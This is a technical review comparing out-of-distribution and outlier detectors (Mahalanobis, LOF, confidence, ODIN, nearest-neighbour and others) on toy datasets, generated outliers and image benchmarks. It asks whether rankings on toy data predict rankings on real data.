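In phepy's code for the constant-feature example, the fourth feature is always −0.42 in training. In the 10,000 test inputs, it varies evenly within 0.5 of that value, except in about 100 inputs where it is exactly −0.42, which count as ID. The other nine features have the same distribution in both groups, so only the fourth can distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones.

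The formula for the Mahalanobis distance can't be applied to these data. It divides by the variance in each direction, and the constant feature has zero variance, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Software can get around this in two common ways, which lead to opposite results.

The first is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions where the data vary and puts zero in the rest. The constant feature then has no effect on the distance, so the detector can do no better than guess. With 100 ID inputs, a detector that guessed would score between 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of runs. The Mahalanobis detector's score of 0.455 is within this range, which is consistent with phepy using a pseudo-inverse.

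The second is to add a small number to every variance before inverting. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* adds one millionth, so the detector treats the constant feature as if it had a standard deviation of 0.001. An input that is off by 0.1 adds (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000 to the squared distance, while the other nine features together add about 9. On phepy's test inputs, this would raise the AUROC from chance to about 0.998. If the added number were 0.01, the same input would add 1, and the AUROC would be roughly 0.8.

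A single line of code can therefore determine whether the Mahalanobis detector fails this example completely or solves it almost perfectly. But with a very small correction, a deviation of only 0.01 adds 100 to the squared distance, so the detector would flag the input even if the deviation were just measurement noise.

The autoencoder's results have a similar explanation. Tyree and colleagues first scored each input by the sum of its squared reconstruction errors, which gave an AUROC of 0.503. A network that compresses ten features to one number reconstructs most of them badly even on familiar inputs. A deviation in the fourth feature adds at most 0.25 to the sum, which is easy to miss among those errors. But the network can learn to always output −0.42 for the fourth feature, so its error on that feature is tiny in training. The Mahalanobis distance divides each error by its usual size,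 which makes even a small deviation stand out, and the AUROC rises to 0.999. The network's slight inaccuracy probably keeps the variance of that error just above zero, so it serves the same purpose as the small correction.

LOF has no such scaling. If an input's nearest neighbours are at a distance of 1 in the other nine features, a typical deviation of 0.25 in the fourth increases the total distance to only 1.03. LOF's AUROC of 0.558 is close to chance.

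The Gaussian process probably succeeds because it uses the target. The training data show how the target responds to the nine features that vary, but not how it responds to the fourth, so the predictions become less certain as the fourth feature moves away from −0.42.

This uncertainty is appropriate, although the shift is sometimes harmless. phepy calculates the target as a weighted sum of the features and draws each weight at random from −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The constant feature therefore has no effect on the target in a third of the datasets. In the rest, a deviation of 0.5 in that feature changes the target by 0.5 or 1. No detector can use the training data to tell these cases apart, because a feature that never varied could have had any weight.

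Tyree and colleagues also trained a small neural network to separate the training points from artificial OOD points. When they scattered the artificial points at random, the AUROC was 0.973 on the line and 0.964 on the circle, but only 0.547 with the constant feature. They attribute this failure to overlap between the artificial points and the real ones.

Artificial points from an adversarial search raised the last score to 0.999. The search moved points in the direction that most increased the error of an ideal detector, which already knew which feature was constant. Tyree and colleagues describe the result as a best case because an operator with such a detector would not need to train another.

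### How the ID region affects the scores

The Mahalanobis detector's near-perfect score on the line depends on the definition of ID. In phepy's code, the training points lie from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 on the horizontal axis, and the noise around the line has a standard deviation of 0.1. The test inputs form a fine grid from −2 to 12. An input counts as ID if it is within 0.2 of the line, even in the gap between the two training ranges or beyond their outer ends. About 43% of the ID region therefore has almost no training points.

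This definition suits the Mahalanobis detector well. The training points have a standard deviation of about 3.6 along the line and 0.1 across it, so a step across the line adds far more to the distance than an equal step along it. The furthest input on the line has a distance of 2.2, while an input one unit to the side of the line has a distance of at least 10.

LOF gives high scores to inputs in the gap and beyond the ends, because there are no training points nearby. Suppose a detector ranked the two stretches with training points above everything else and gave the rest of the plane a single score. It would have an AUROC of

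0.57 + 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.79

LOF's 0.827 is only a little higher. Most of its apparent weakness on the line comes from a mismatch with the definition, since it scored 0.999 on the circle, where training points surround the whole curve.

Tyree and colleagues write in the phepy documentation that treating the gap as OOD may be too conservative if a model can interpolate between the two groups. In this example it can, because the target rises steadily along the line. With real data, the operator may not know what happens in the gap.

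If only the stretches with training points counted as ID, the hypothetical detector would score 1, but the Mahalanobis detector would still score about 0.99. The gap and the ends make up only about 2% of the OOD area under this stricter definition, so wrongly accepting them barely lowers its score. Under the original definition, they make up 43% of the ID area, so rejecting them lowers LOF's score much more. AUROC on an evenly spaced grid weights mistakes by area, whereas an operator cares about how often inputs fall where the detector is wrong. If most new inputs fell in the gap and the model was unreliable there, the Mahalanobis detector would be a poor choice despite its high score.

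The choice of measure also affects how detectors compare. phepy converts each detector's score to a confidence, which is the share of held-out ID points that are at least as unfamiliar as the input. Held-out ID points therefore get confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even an ideal detector gives many of them low confidence. On the line, phepy's ideal detector has an AUROC of 1 but an F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the share of ID inputs recognised) of only 0.56. One of the networks trained on adversarial points has an F1 score of 0.935, because it gives most ID inputs a high confidence. That it scores higher than the ideal detector suggests that F1 reflects how a method expresses confidence as well as how well it separates the inputs.

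### When can a detector recognise a new class?

A detector that works from a trained classifier has a further limit, because the classifier may ignore the feature that makes an input unfamiliar. Long and colleagues built a four-dimensional example to demonstrate this. They drew 1,000 training points from each of four Gaussian classes, all with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and with centres at

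(2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2)

The first two features distinguish the classes, while the last two have the same distribution in every class. Long and colleagues use "semantic difference space" for the directions in which the class centres differ, and "covariate space" for the directions at right angles to those. They rotated all the data at random, so that no single coordinate belonged to either space.

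They trained a linear classifier on these points. The last two features carry no information about the class, so any weight on them only adds noise to the outputs, and training shrinks those weights towards zero. Long and colleagues prove that once those weights are zero, two Gaussian groups whose centres differ only in the covariate space produce the same distribution of outputs, however far apart they are, so no detector that uses only the outputs can separate them.

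The test of this prediction compared points from the first training class with points from new classes. It used three detectors that depend on the classifier: its confidence in the most likely class, the energy score, which combines its outputs for all the classes, and GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient. The test left out methods that use the features directly, because the true features are available in this example and such methods could exploit them. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, calculated from the distributions, for one such method, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre.

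| Centre of new class | Confidence | Energy | GradNorm | Mahalanobis on the four features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| (2, 2, −2, 2) | 0.514 | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.98 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.504 | over 0.99 |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 0.784 | 0.752 | 0.738 | 0.61 |
| (0, 2, −2, 2) | 0.786 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.99 |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | 0.795 | 0.737 | 0.742 | over 0.99 |

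The first row is a control, because the "new" class is identical to the first training class. In the next two rows, the new class differs only in the covariate space, and the three classifier-based detectors do no better than chance, as the theorem predicts. They improve once the first feature changes, and further changes in the covariate space make almost no difference.

The Mahalanobis distance easily detects a class that is four standard deviations away in the third feature, which the classifier does not use. But it is worse than the classifier-based detectors on the class at (0, 2, 2, 2), which lies halfway between two training classes. The classifier has low confidence there, but many of the class's points are close to the centre of one training class or the other.

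The classifier-based detectors work only if a new class differs from the training classes in the semantic difference space, but such a difference isn't sufficient. All the detectable classes in this experiment are centred on the boundary between two training classes. A new class at (4, 4, 2, 2) would also differ in the first two features, but it would lie further from every boundary than the first training class does. The classifier would therefore be more confident about it, and the confidence detector's AUROC would fall below 0.5.

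Long and colleagues conclude that a fair benchmark should choose OOD inputs that differ mainly in the semantic difference space. By this standard, a new dog breed is a reasonable OOD input for a classifier trained on ImageNet, which labels many breeds separately, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, where every dog has the same label.

The rule makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but it doesn't protect an operator from new classes that differ only in the covariate space. The classifier would confidently assign inputs from the class at (2, 2, −2, −2) to the first training class. These predictions are all wrong if the inputs are a new class, but they are right if the inputs are members of the first class under different lighting, and an alarm would then be unnecessary. The inputs could be identical in both cases, so the label "OOD" depends on information that the detector doesn't have.

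The same pattern appears in real images. Long and colleagues used pictures of 300 kinds of object in five visual styles to train two networks, one to name the object and the other to name the style. They then tested both on new kinds of object in the familiar styles. The confidence detector had an AUROC of 0.751 with the object network and 0.514 with the style network. A nearest-neighbour detector on the embeddings had AUROCs of 0.652 and 0.513, respectively.

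In a second experiment, they trained one network with 100 dog breeds as separate classes and another with the same breeds merged into a single class alongside 99 other kinds of object. On new breeds, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.754 with the first network and 0.503 with the second. Changing the training labels can therefore remove information from the embeddings that a distance-based detector relies on, even when the dog photographs are the same.

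The theory fits less well when the pictures are in a style the network has never seen. A network trained to name objects should ignore style, but its confidence detector scored 0.804 on quick line drawings. Long and colleagues suggest that such drawings also change the features that identify the object, which would explain why the network named only 14.5% of them correctly. On clip art, also new to the network, it named 61.7% correctly and the confidence detector scored only 0.530.

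The nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.737 on the same clip art, so the embeddings must have kept some information about style that the network's confidence hardly reflected. Whether this is an advantage depends on the operator's purpose, because a detector that rejected all the clip art would discard the majority of images that the network labels correctly.

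## Do methods rank the same on toy data and on real data?

Researchers often use toy data to decide which methods to recommend. The recommendation holds for real data only if the methods rank in a similar order there. Two studies each ran the same methods on toy data and on images, so we can compare the rankings. One study compares two-sample tests, the kind of test a shift monitor uses, and the other compares OOD detectors.

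### Five comparisons for two-sample tests

Liu and colleagues used two toy problems in their 2020 paper on learned kernels. In one, the Blob data, each distribution is an equal mixture of nine Gaussian clouds on a three-by-three grid, with neighbouring centres one unit apart. In the first distribution, every cloud is round, with a variance of 0.03 in each direction. In the second, four clouds have correlations between −0.67 and −0.87, four have correlations between 0.67 and 0.87, and the middle cloud is round. The two distributions have the same marginal distributions and mean, and they also have the same overall covariance because the positive and negative correlations cancel.

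The high-dimensional mixtures have two clouds each, one centred at 0 in every feature and the other at 0.5. In the second distribution, the first two features have a correlation of 0.5 in one cloud and −0.5 in the other. The other features are the same in both distributions, but they help show which cloud a point belongs to.

Both designs suit the paper's own method, a kernel that can vary across the space. Earlier researchers had also used Blob data, but Liu and colleagues gave the clouds different shapes to show the benefit of such kernels. They also invented the mixtures.

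They also ran the tests on three less artificial comparisons:

- The Higgs data contain four measurements of particle jets, from collisions that produced a Higgs boson and collisions that did not. Baldi and colleagues, who published the data in 2014, produced both kinds by computer simulation.
- The MNIST comparison sets real images of handwritten digits against images from a generative network trained to imitate them.
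- The last comparison is between the CIFAR-10 test images and CIFAR-10.1, the later collection made to resemble them.

The CIFAR comparison is the only one with real data on both sides, and the only one where nobody knew the right answer beforehand. The researchers who collected CIFAR-10.1 had trained a classifier to tell the two collections apart, and it found no significant difference.

### Ten tests on four datasets

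For four of the five comparisons, Liu and colleagues published the power of ten variants of their test, all built around the same network. The variants differ in their kernel and in what the network is trained to do. The sign kernel uses only the class that a classifier assigns to each point, while the linear kernel uses the classifier's score. The Gaussian kernel compares the features that the network computes, and the deep kernel combines that kernel with an ordinary one on the raw inputs. The network is trained to classify the two samples correctly, to maximise the MMD between them, or to maximise an estimate of the test's power.

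The table gives each variant's power in percent, with its rank in brackets. The sample sizes were 360 for Blob, 4,000 for the ten-dimensional mixtures, 3,000 for Higgs and 400 for MNIST.

| Kernel, training goal | Blob | Mixtures | Higgs | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, classify | 83.5 (10) | 47.2 (7) | 25.7 (9) | 64.6 (10) |
| Linear, classify | 94.2 (5) | 58.5 (4) | 39.9 (2) | 70.6 (8) |
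| Gaussian, classify | 90.1 (7) | 28.7 (9) | 35.3 (6) | 78.4 (6) |
| Deep, classify | 90.0 (8) | 30.2 (8) | 38.4 (3) | 80.3 (5) |
| Linear, MMD | 85.1 (9) | 49.4 (6) | 32.1 (7) | 84.5 (4) |
| Gaussian, MMD | 96.0 (3) | 22.3 (10) | 25.4 (10) | 68.0 (9) |
| Deep, MMD | 90.6 (6) | 53.9 (5) | 37.9 (4) | 76.0 (7) |
| Linear, power | 95.2 (4) | 63.5 (2) | 29.5 (8) | 93.5 (3) |
| Gaussian, power | 96.6 (2) | 60.4 (3) | 36.4 (5) | 97.6 (2) |
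| Deep, power | **98.5 (1)** | **65.9 (1)** | **40.3 (1)** | **99.6 (1)** |

The deep kernel trained for power, the method the paper proposes, ranks first on every dataset. The order of the other methods changes a good deal. The Gaussian kernel trained for MMD is third on Blob but last on the mixtures and on Higgs. The linear kernel trained for power is second on the mixtures and eighth on Higgs.

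Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. If d is the difference between a test's ranks on two datasets and n is the number of tests, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Liu and colleagues did not calculate it, but it can be derived from their figures. For Blob and MNIST, the squared rank differences add up to 82, so ρ = 1 − 492/990 = 0.50.

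| Datasets | All ten tests | Without the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Blob and MNIST | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Mixtures and MNIST | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Blob and Higgs | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Mixtures and Higgs | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Blob and mixtures | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Higgs and MNIST | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The first four rows pair a toy dataset with a more realistic one, and their correlations average 0.49. The correlation is 0.53 between the two toy datasets and 0.43 between Higgs and MNIST. In this study, rankings on toy data were not good predictors of rankings on realistic data, but they were about as good as rankings on another realistic dataset. Two unrelated rankings of ten tests would have a correlation beyond ±0.65 about 5% of the time, so only the mixtures and MNIST clearly agree more than expected by chance.

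Sampling error probably makes the agreement look worse than it is, especially on Higgs. The paper reports standard errors of about five percentage points for three of the Higgs variants, and all ten powers lie between 25% and 40%, so repeating the experiment could change many of the ranks. The winner leads second place by only 0.4 points, and with samples of 1,000 a plain Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth did slightly better than the deep kernel.

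### What carried over

The toy data were more useful for the narrower question of how to train the kernel. Training for power beat both training for MMD and training to classify with all three kernels (linear, Gaussian and deep) on Blob, the mixtures and MNIST, and with two of the three on Higgs, for a total of 11 wins in 12 comparisons. One reason to expect this on any dataset is that the training goal approximates the quantity that the experiment measures. The toy data did not consistently favor either of the other two goals over the other.

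Liu and colleagues also ran six complete tests on CIFAR-10.1, which was not among the datasets for the ten variants. Each test used 1,000 images from each collection for training and 1,031 for testing. The table compares the results with the same tests' average power on Higgs and MNIST, taken over several sample sizes.

| Test | Higgs | MNIST | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with the deep kernel | 57.9% | 91.0% | 74.4% |
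| Mean embedding, which compares similarities at a few chosen points | 39.5% | 86.7% | 58.8% |
| Classifier, comparing scores | 50.6% | 78.3% | 52.9% |
| Classifier, comparing accuracy with chance | 49.7% | 76.8% | 45.2% |
| MMD with a tuned Gaussian kernel | 56.4% | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| Smooth characteristic functions, which compare frequencies | 28.3% | 24.3% | 17.1% |

The methods rank in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10.1, even though one side of the MNIST comparison is artificial. That order has a rank correlation of only 0.49 with the order on Higgs. The tuned Gaussian kernel ranks second and the mean embedding fifth on Higgs, and their positions are reversed on the two image datasets.

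Part of the reason may be that the learned tests differ slightly between datasets. Liu and colleagues built them from convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in a picture, when the data were images. They used small fully connected networks for Blob, the mixtures and Higgs. A toy result for the deep kernel is therefore weak evidence of how well its image version recognises pictures. Still, the deep kernel and the two classifier tests ranked in the same order on both toy datasets and CIFAR-10.1.

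### Two toy datasets with opposite winners

Toy data can also show why detectors disagree. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, built two small datasets in the plane for this purpose:

- In the first dataset, the two ID classes are clouds of 100 points around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2). The 40 OOD points surround (6.5, 6.5). All three clouds have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction.
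- In the second dataset, one ID class has nine points on a circle of radius 2.5 around (−5, −5) and six outliers near (−0.8, −0.8). The other has 15 points on a circle of the same radius around (8, 8). Ten OOD points lie around (0, 0).

They compared two detectors. One uses the confidence of a linear classifier, and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point. Both approaches classified the ID test points perfectly, but their AUROCs on the OOD points were opposite:

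| Toy dataset | Nearest-neighbour distance | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.325 | 1 |

In the first dataset, the classifier's boundary crosses the diagonal near (−6, −6). The ID classes are about 5.7 from the boundary and the OOD points about 17.7, so the classifier is most confident about the OOD points. The nearest-neighbour detector easily identifies them as OOD because they are about 12 from the closest training class.

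In the second dataset, a boundary midway between the classes passes near (2.7, 2.7). The OOD points lie closer to it than any ID point does, so confidence separates the two groups perfectly. But the OOD points are also only about 1.1 away from the six outliers. Neighbouring points on the circles are 1.0 or 1.7 apart, and the gaps grow when the researcher sets aside half of the points for testing. Many ID points are therefore further from the training data than the OOD points are. The score of 0.325 is imprecise, with a standard error of roughly 0.11, because it is based on ten OOD points and about 15 ID test points.

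### Sixteen pairs of image collections

Tajwar and colleagues then trained networks on three image collections and tested them on seven. The training collections were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They removed pairs of training and test collections that shared classes, which left 16 pairs.

They compared four detectors without using OOD images for tuning: confidence, the Mahalanobis distance, ODIN, and their own method, POD. ODIN divides the classifier's outputs by a large number before computing confidence. POD measures the average squared distance from an input to 20 training images of each class and keeps the smallest average. The next table shows the number of pairs on which each detector performed best.

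| Detector | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 10 | 3 |
| ODIN | 4 | 12 |
| POD | 2 | 1 |
| Confidence | 0 | 0 |

Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs with all the training data, but on only three with a tenth of it. Reducing the training data changed which detector was best on ten of the pairs, even though the images to detect were the same. So the detector that does best on a real benchmark may not be the best even on the same images if the operator has less training data.

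The counts hide the size of the differences, which a few of the pairs show. The figures are AUROCs.

| ID images | OOD images | Confidence, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | Confidence, 10% | Mahalanobis, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.867 | **0.897** | **0.778** | 0.727 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | **0.781** | 0.753 | **0.610** | 0.553 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.950 | **0.951** | 0.605 | **0.897** |
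| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.827 | **0.869** | **0.661** | 0.509 |
| SVHN | LSUN (scenes) | 0.948 | **0.960** | **0.922** | 0.921 |

SVHN is the training collection in six of the 16 pairs, and with all the data Mahalanobis beat confidence by at most 0.012 in each. These narrow wins count as much as a lead of 0.29. The 16 pairs also share only three training collections, so they provide less evidence than 16 independent comparisons would.

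Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline of Mahalanobis to its covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. This is probably only part of the explanation. With a tenth of the data, the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy fell from 79% to 37%, so every detector had poorer embeddings. On the LSUN scenes, POD lost 0.21 of AUROC even though it needs no covariance matrix. Mahalanobis lost 0.36, and the extra loss fits the covariance explanation.

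Tuning the settings of ODIN and Mahalanobis on OOD images did not produce a consistent winner either. After tuning, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the training data and on six with a tenth of it. In one case, with a tenth of CIFAR-10 for training and SVHN as the OOD images, the settings mattered more than the choice of detector. Tuning raised ODIN's AUROC there from 0.555 to 0.935.

### Why the toy data explain the disagreement but don't predict the winner

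In the two toy datasets, which method does better depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie. Confidence works when they lie near the boundary between classes, and distance works when they lie far from the training points. The four-dimensional example of Long and colleagues had the same pattern, since its classifier-based detectors recognised only new classes that lay between the old ones. But to predict the better method from this, an operator would have to know where unfamiliar inputs will fall in the network's embedding, and with that knowledge would hardly need a detector.

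The appearance of the images isn't enough to predict which method will do better. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar photographs, yet Mahalanobis does better when CIFAR-10 is the training set, and confidence does better when the two swap roles. The positions of the embeddings depend on which classes the network learned to separate and how much data it learned from.

The toy results also don't apply to distance-based detectors as a group. Tajwar and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour distance on the toy data and the Mahalanobis distance on the images. On the second toy dataset, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean would have an AUROC of about 0.87, calculated from the coordinates using all 30 ID points. The few outliers near the OOD points affect its class means and covariance much less than they affect the nearest-neighbour distance.

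One study tested three ways of combining distances on both toy data and images. The first takes the average distance to each class and keeps the smallest, the second uses the distance to the single closest training point, and the third averages over all classes. The image tests used a network trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | Average to the closest class | Closest single point | Average over all classes |
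|---|---|---|---|
| Second toy dataset | **1** | 0.325 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | **0.779** | 0.771 | 0.774 |
| SVHN | **0.762** | 0.710 | 0.441 |
| CelebA (faces) | **0.777** | 0.744 | 0.759 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.730 | **0.762** | 0.759 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.774 | 0.807 | **0.827** |

The rule that does best on the toy data is also best on three of the five image collections and has the best average, so it was a reasonable choice for POD. But only SVHN reproduces the full toy ranking, and the rule that scores 0 on the toy data is the best on LSUN. It fails on the toy data because the OOD points lie between the only two classes, so their average distance is smaller than that of any ID point. With ten classes in a high-dimensional embedding, OOD images need not lie between the classes. When Tajwar and colleagues retrained the network to recognise whether two images belong to the same class, the rule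 that scored 0 on the toy data was the best on four of the five collections.

### Large benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers tested earlier detectors on few image collections. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found that 87% used CIFAR-10. The detectors ranked differently on their new benchmark, which used larger photographs and sorted the classes by how similar their meanings were.

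Recent benchmarks are much larger and still have no consistent winner. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. The best detector, SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations, had a mean rank of 5.15, where 1 would mean it always came first.

Krumpl and colleagues also measured the sources of variation in AUROC. The type of OOD image accounted for 34% of it, and the particular combination of network and detector for another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Several leading detectors, including SCALE, performed best or nearly best on the network version with standard training, which is probably the version their developers had used. If developers adjust their methods until they work on a standard network, results on that network can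 mislead in the same way as results on a toy dataset.

The pattern extends beyond ResNet-50. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors for models that link images with text, such as CLIP, and found that the detectors' rankings reversed repeatedly over 17 datasets as the familiar images changed. *SABRE* (2026) used five image encoders and found that detectors based on confidence or on matching class names performed best on natural photographs. On images of tissue, those detectors fell to chance or below, while detectors based on the density of the training data remained useful.

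When the top methods are this close, naming a single winner may be a mistake. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead reports, separately for each network and type of shift, the detectors that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the best one. The same approach would suit the ten two-sample tests on Higgs, where the top two differ by less than half a percentage point.

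More controlled data has also given too favourable a picture of methods that estimate accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such methods, some based on distances between distributions, on 29 shifted datasets. The methods worked on images with artificial corruptions, the kind of data most earlier papers had used, but performed poorly on varied natural shifts.

### Where distance-based detectors now stand

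The Mahalanobis distance ranks higher than it did in 2021, when Tajwar and colleagues cited work in which plain confidence beat it on ImageNet. A newer version, Mahalanobis++, scales every embedding to the same length before fitting the class means and covariance. Another, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole. *MahaVar* (2026) extends these methods by adding the variance of an image's distances to the different classes, which tends to be higher for a familiar image because it is close to one class and far from the rest.

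In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested the newer versions on a difficult set of OOD images. They searched ImageNet's validation photographs for ones that belong to none of its 1,000 classes and found 655 that annotators could identify with confidence. More than half show a close relative of an ImageNet class, such as another breed or a related species. Because the photographs come from the same source as the ID images, a detector can't rely on differences in style.

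Of 21 detectors tested on eight networks, a version of Mahalanobis++ had the lowest FPR95 on six. Its lead over the next detector was small, at 2.1 points on ResNet-50 and 2.8 on the network with the best result. With 655 images, each estimate has a standard error of up to two points, but comparisons between detectors are more precise because all of them were tested on the same images. Even the best result was an FPR95 of 64.4%, which means the detector accepted almost two-thirds of the unfamiliar images.

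Rozumnyi and colleagues also found the best detector for each of 15 OOD collections, using their most accurate network. A member of the Mahalanobis family had the lowest FPR95 on eight of them, and five other detectors shared the remaining seven. On six of the 15 collections, the detector with the lowest FPR95 was not the one with the highest AUROC. Mahalanobis++ is therefore a sensible first choice for a network trained on ImageNet, but an operator who picked it without testing would often miss a better detector.

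Distance-based detectors also depend less on how developers train the network. Krumpl and colleagues recommend nearest-neighbour and relative Mahalanobis detectors, among others, for networks with heavily modified training, because their performance changes less. Distance-based detectors also confuse unfamiliar images with difficult ones less often than confidence does. When the network had classified the ID images correctly, confidence had an AUROC of 0.907 and the nearest-neighbour detector 0.891. When it had misclassified them, confidence fell to 0.677 and the nearest-neighbour detector only to 0.840. But distance is worse at finding the network's mistakes on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.632 compared with 0.848 for confidence. An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers may therefore prefer confidence even where distance is the better OOD detector.

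OOD detection remains difficult on industrial images, even though they are taken under more controlled conditions than photographs from the web. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed 3.1 million objects, mostly food, as they fell through a sorting machine. They tested 22 detectors and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved even when the OOD images look nothing like the training images.

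The best practical result on Fi-ImageNet-1k came from a method that uses a model linking images with text, rather than distance to training images. It checks whether a photograph matches an ImageNet class name better than it matches the names of similar classes outside ImageNet. With about 20 such names per class from a language model, the best FPR95 was 51.3%, and adding words from a dictionary lowered it to 51.2%. When the list contained the correct names of the OOD classes, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. The model's embeddings could therefore separate nearly all of these images, but only with the names of the unfamiliar classes, which an operator would not normally have.

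## Do outliers generated from real data predict real performance better?

Researchers can generate outliers from a model of real data, which is a middle option between toy datasets, such as a pair of spirals, and real ones, such as a collection of photographs. As with a toy dataset, the researcher decides how the outliers differ from the familiar examples, but the data keep some of the structure of real measurements, images or text. Several studies have run the same detectors on generated and real examples, which shows how far results on one carry over to the other.

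### Outliers of a known type

An outlier is a point that differs from most of the others in its dataset. Researchers who compare outlier detectors usually take a real classification dataset and treat one class as the outliers, but these classes have little in common across datasets. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) gives two examples. In a cancer dataset, the malignant cases lie far from the benign ones and from each other. In a dataset of satellite images, the diseased trees lie close together and close to everything else. Averaging a detector's results over both datasets therefore gives little information about which kinds of outliers it can find.

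Steinbuss and Böhm therefore generate outliers of one type at a time:

1. They fit a probability distribution to the normal points of a real dataset.
2. They draw new normal points from that distribution.
3. They change the distribution in one specific way and draw the outliers from the changed version.
4. They give each detector the mixture, without labels, and check how well its scores pick out the outliers, which make up 5% of the points.

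Unlike the OOD detectors in earlier sections, these detectors have no clean training set, so the outliers can also distort their estimates of what is normal.

The change in the third step determines the type of outlier:

- Local outliers lie near a cluster but not in it. Steinbuss and Böhm fit a mixture of Gaussian clouds to the normal points, then multiply each cloud's covariance by 5, which scatters the outliers about 2.2 times as widely around the same centres.
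- Dependency outliers have ordinary values in every feature but in unusual combinations. The fitted model separates the distribution of each feature from the copula, the part that describes how the features vary together. The outliers keep the first and lose the second, so their features are independent.
- Global outliers are spread evenly over a box slightly larger than the range of the data, so most of them lie far from any normal point.

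Because the researcher knows both distributions, they can calculate how well a perfect detector would do. For a single Gaussian cloud with two features, the recipe for local outliers puts 45% of the outliers inside the contour that contains 95% of the normal points, and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.83. With ten features, only 4% fall inside and the limit is 0.99. The same factor of 5 therefore makes the problem hard in two dimensions but easy in ten. Dependency outliers can be harder still. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, 54% of the outliers fall inside the 95% contour.

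### A test of realism

Steinbuss and Böhm checked whether their generated normal points were realistic by training a random forest to separate normal points from real outliers, once with real normal points and once with generated ones. They tested both versions on held-out real data. If the generated points are a good substitute, the second version should do almost as well as the first. They measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true labels and 0 for guessing. The median drop in kappa was close to zero with normal points from Gaussian mixtures and slightly larger with those from the copula model.

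They acknowledge a weakness in the test. If a classifier does badly on the real data, it will do about as badly after training on generated data, however unrealistic those data are. They expect this to have little effect because the classifiers did well on most of their datasets. But the test can also miss unrealistic data when a dataset is easy, because a forest can learn to recognise distant real outliers from quite crude normal points.

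Replacing the real outliers with generated ones caused a much larger drop. Steinbuss and Böhm did not count this as a failure because they wanted outliers of a clear type and had not tried to imitate the real ones.

### Which detector wins depends on the outliers

They then compared four kinds of detector on 19 real datasets and their generated counterparts: Isolation Forest, a weighted nearest-neighbour distance, LOF and a kernel density estimate. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and treats points that take few splits to separate from the rest as likely outliers. For nearest neighbours and LOF, they tried both 5 and 100 neighbours.

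| Outliers | Detectors that did well | Detectors that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Isolation Forest, nearest neighbours | |
| Global | about the same order as on real data | LOF with 5 neighbours |
| Local | LOF with 5 neighbours | |
| Dependency | LOF with 5 neighbours | Isolation Forest, LOF and nearest neighbours with 100 neighbours, all close to guessing |

The detectors ranked much as they did on the real data only when the outliers were global. The ranking was also similar in a version of the global test where Steinbuss and Böhm drew both the normal points and the outliers from a uniform distribution. That version was a toy dataset except for its feature ranges, which came from real data, so the type of outlier mattered more in these tests than how closely the data fit real data.

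Every detector scored higher on average with global outliers than with real ones. Steinbuss and Böhm consider the ranking of detectors more informative than their scores, because the researcher can make the outliers easier or harder to detect, for example by changing the factor of 5.

Steinbuss and Böhm also compared the rankings by eye and give no rank correlation, so "similar" is a loose description. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on 690 datasets and found that the rankings depended heavily on which datasets were included. It recommends using at least 200 datasets, about ten times as many as Steinbuss and Böhm had.

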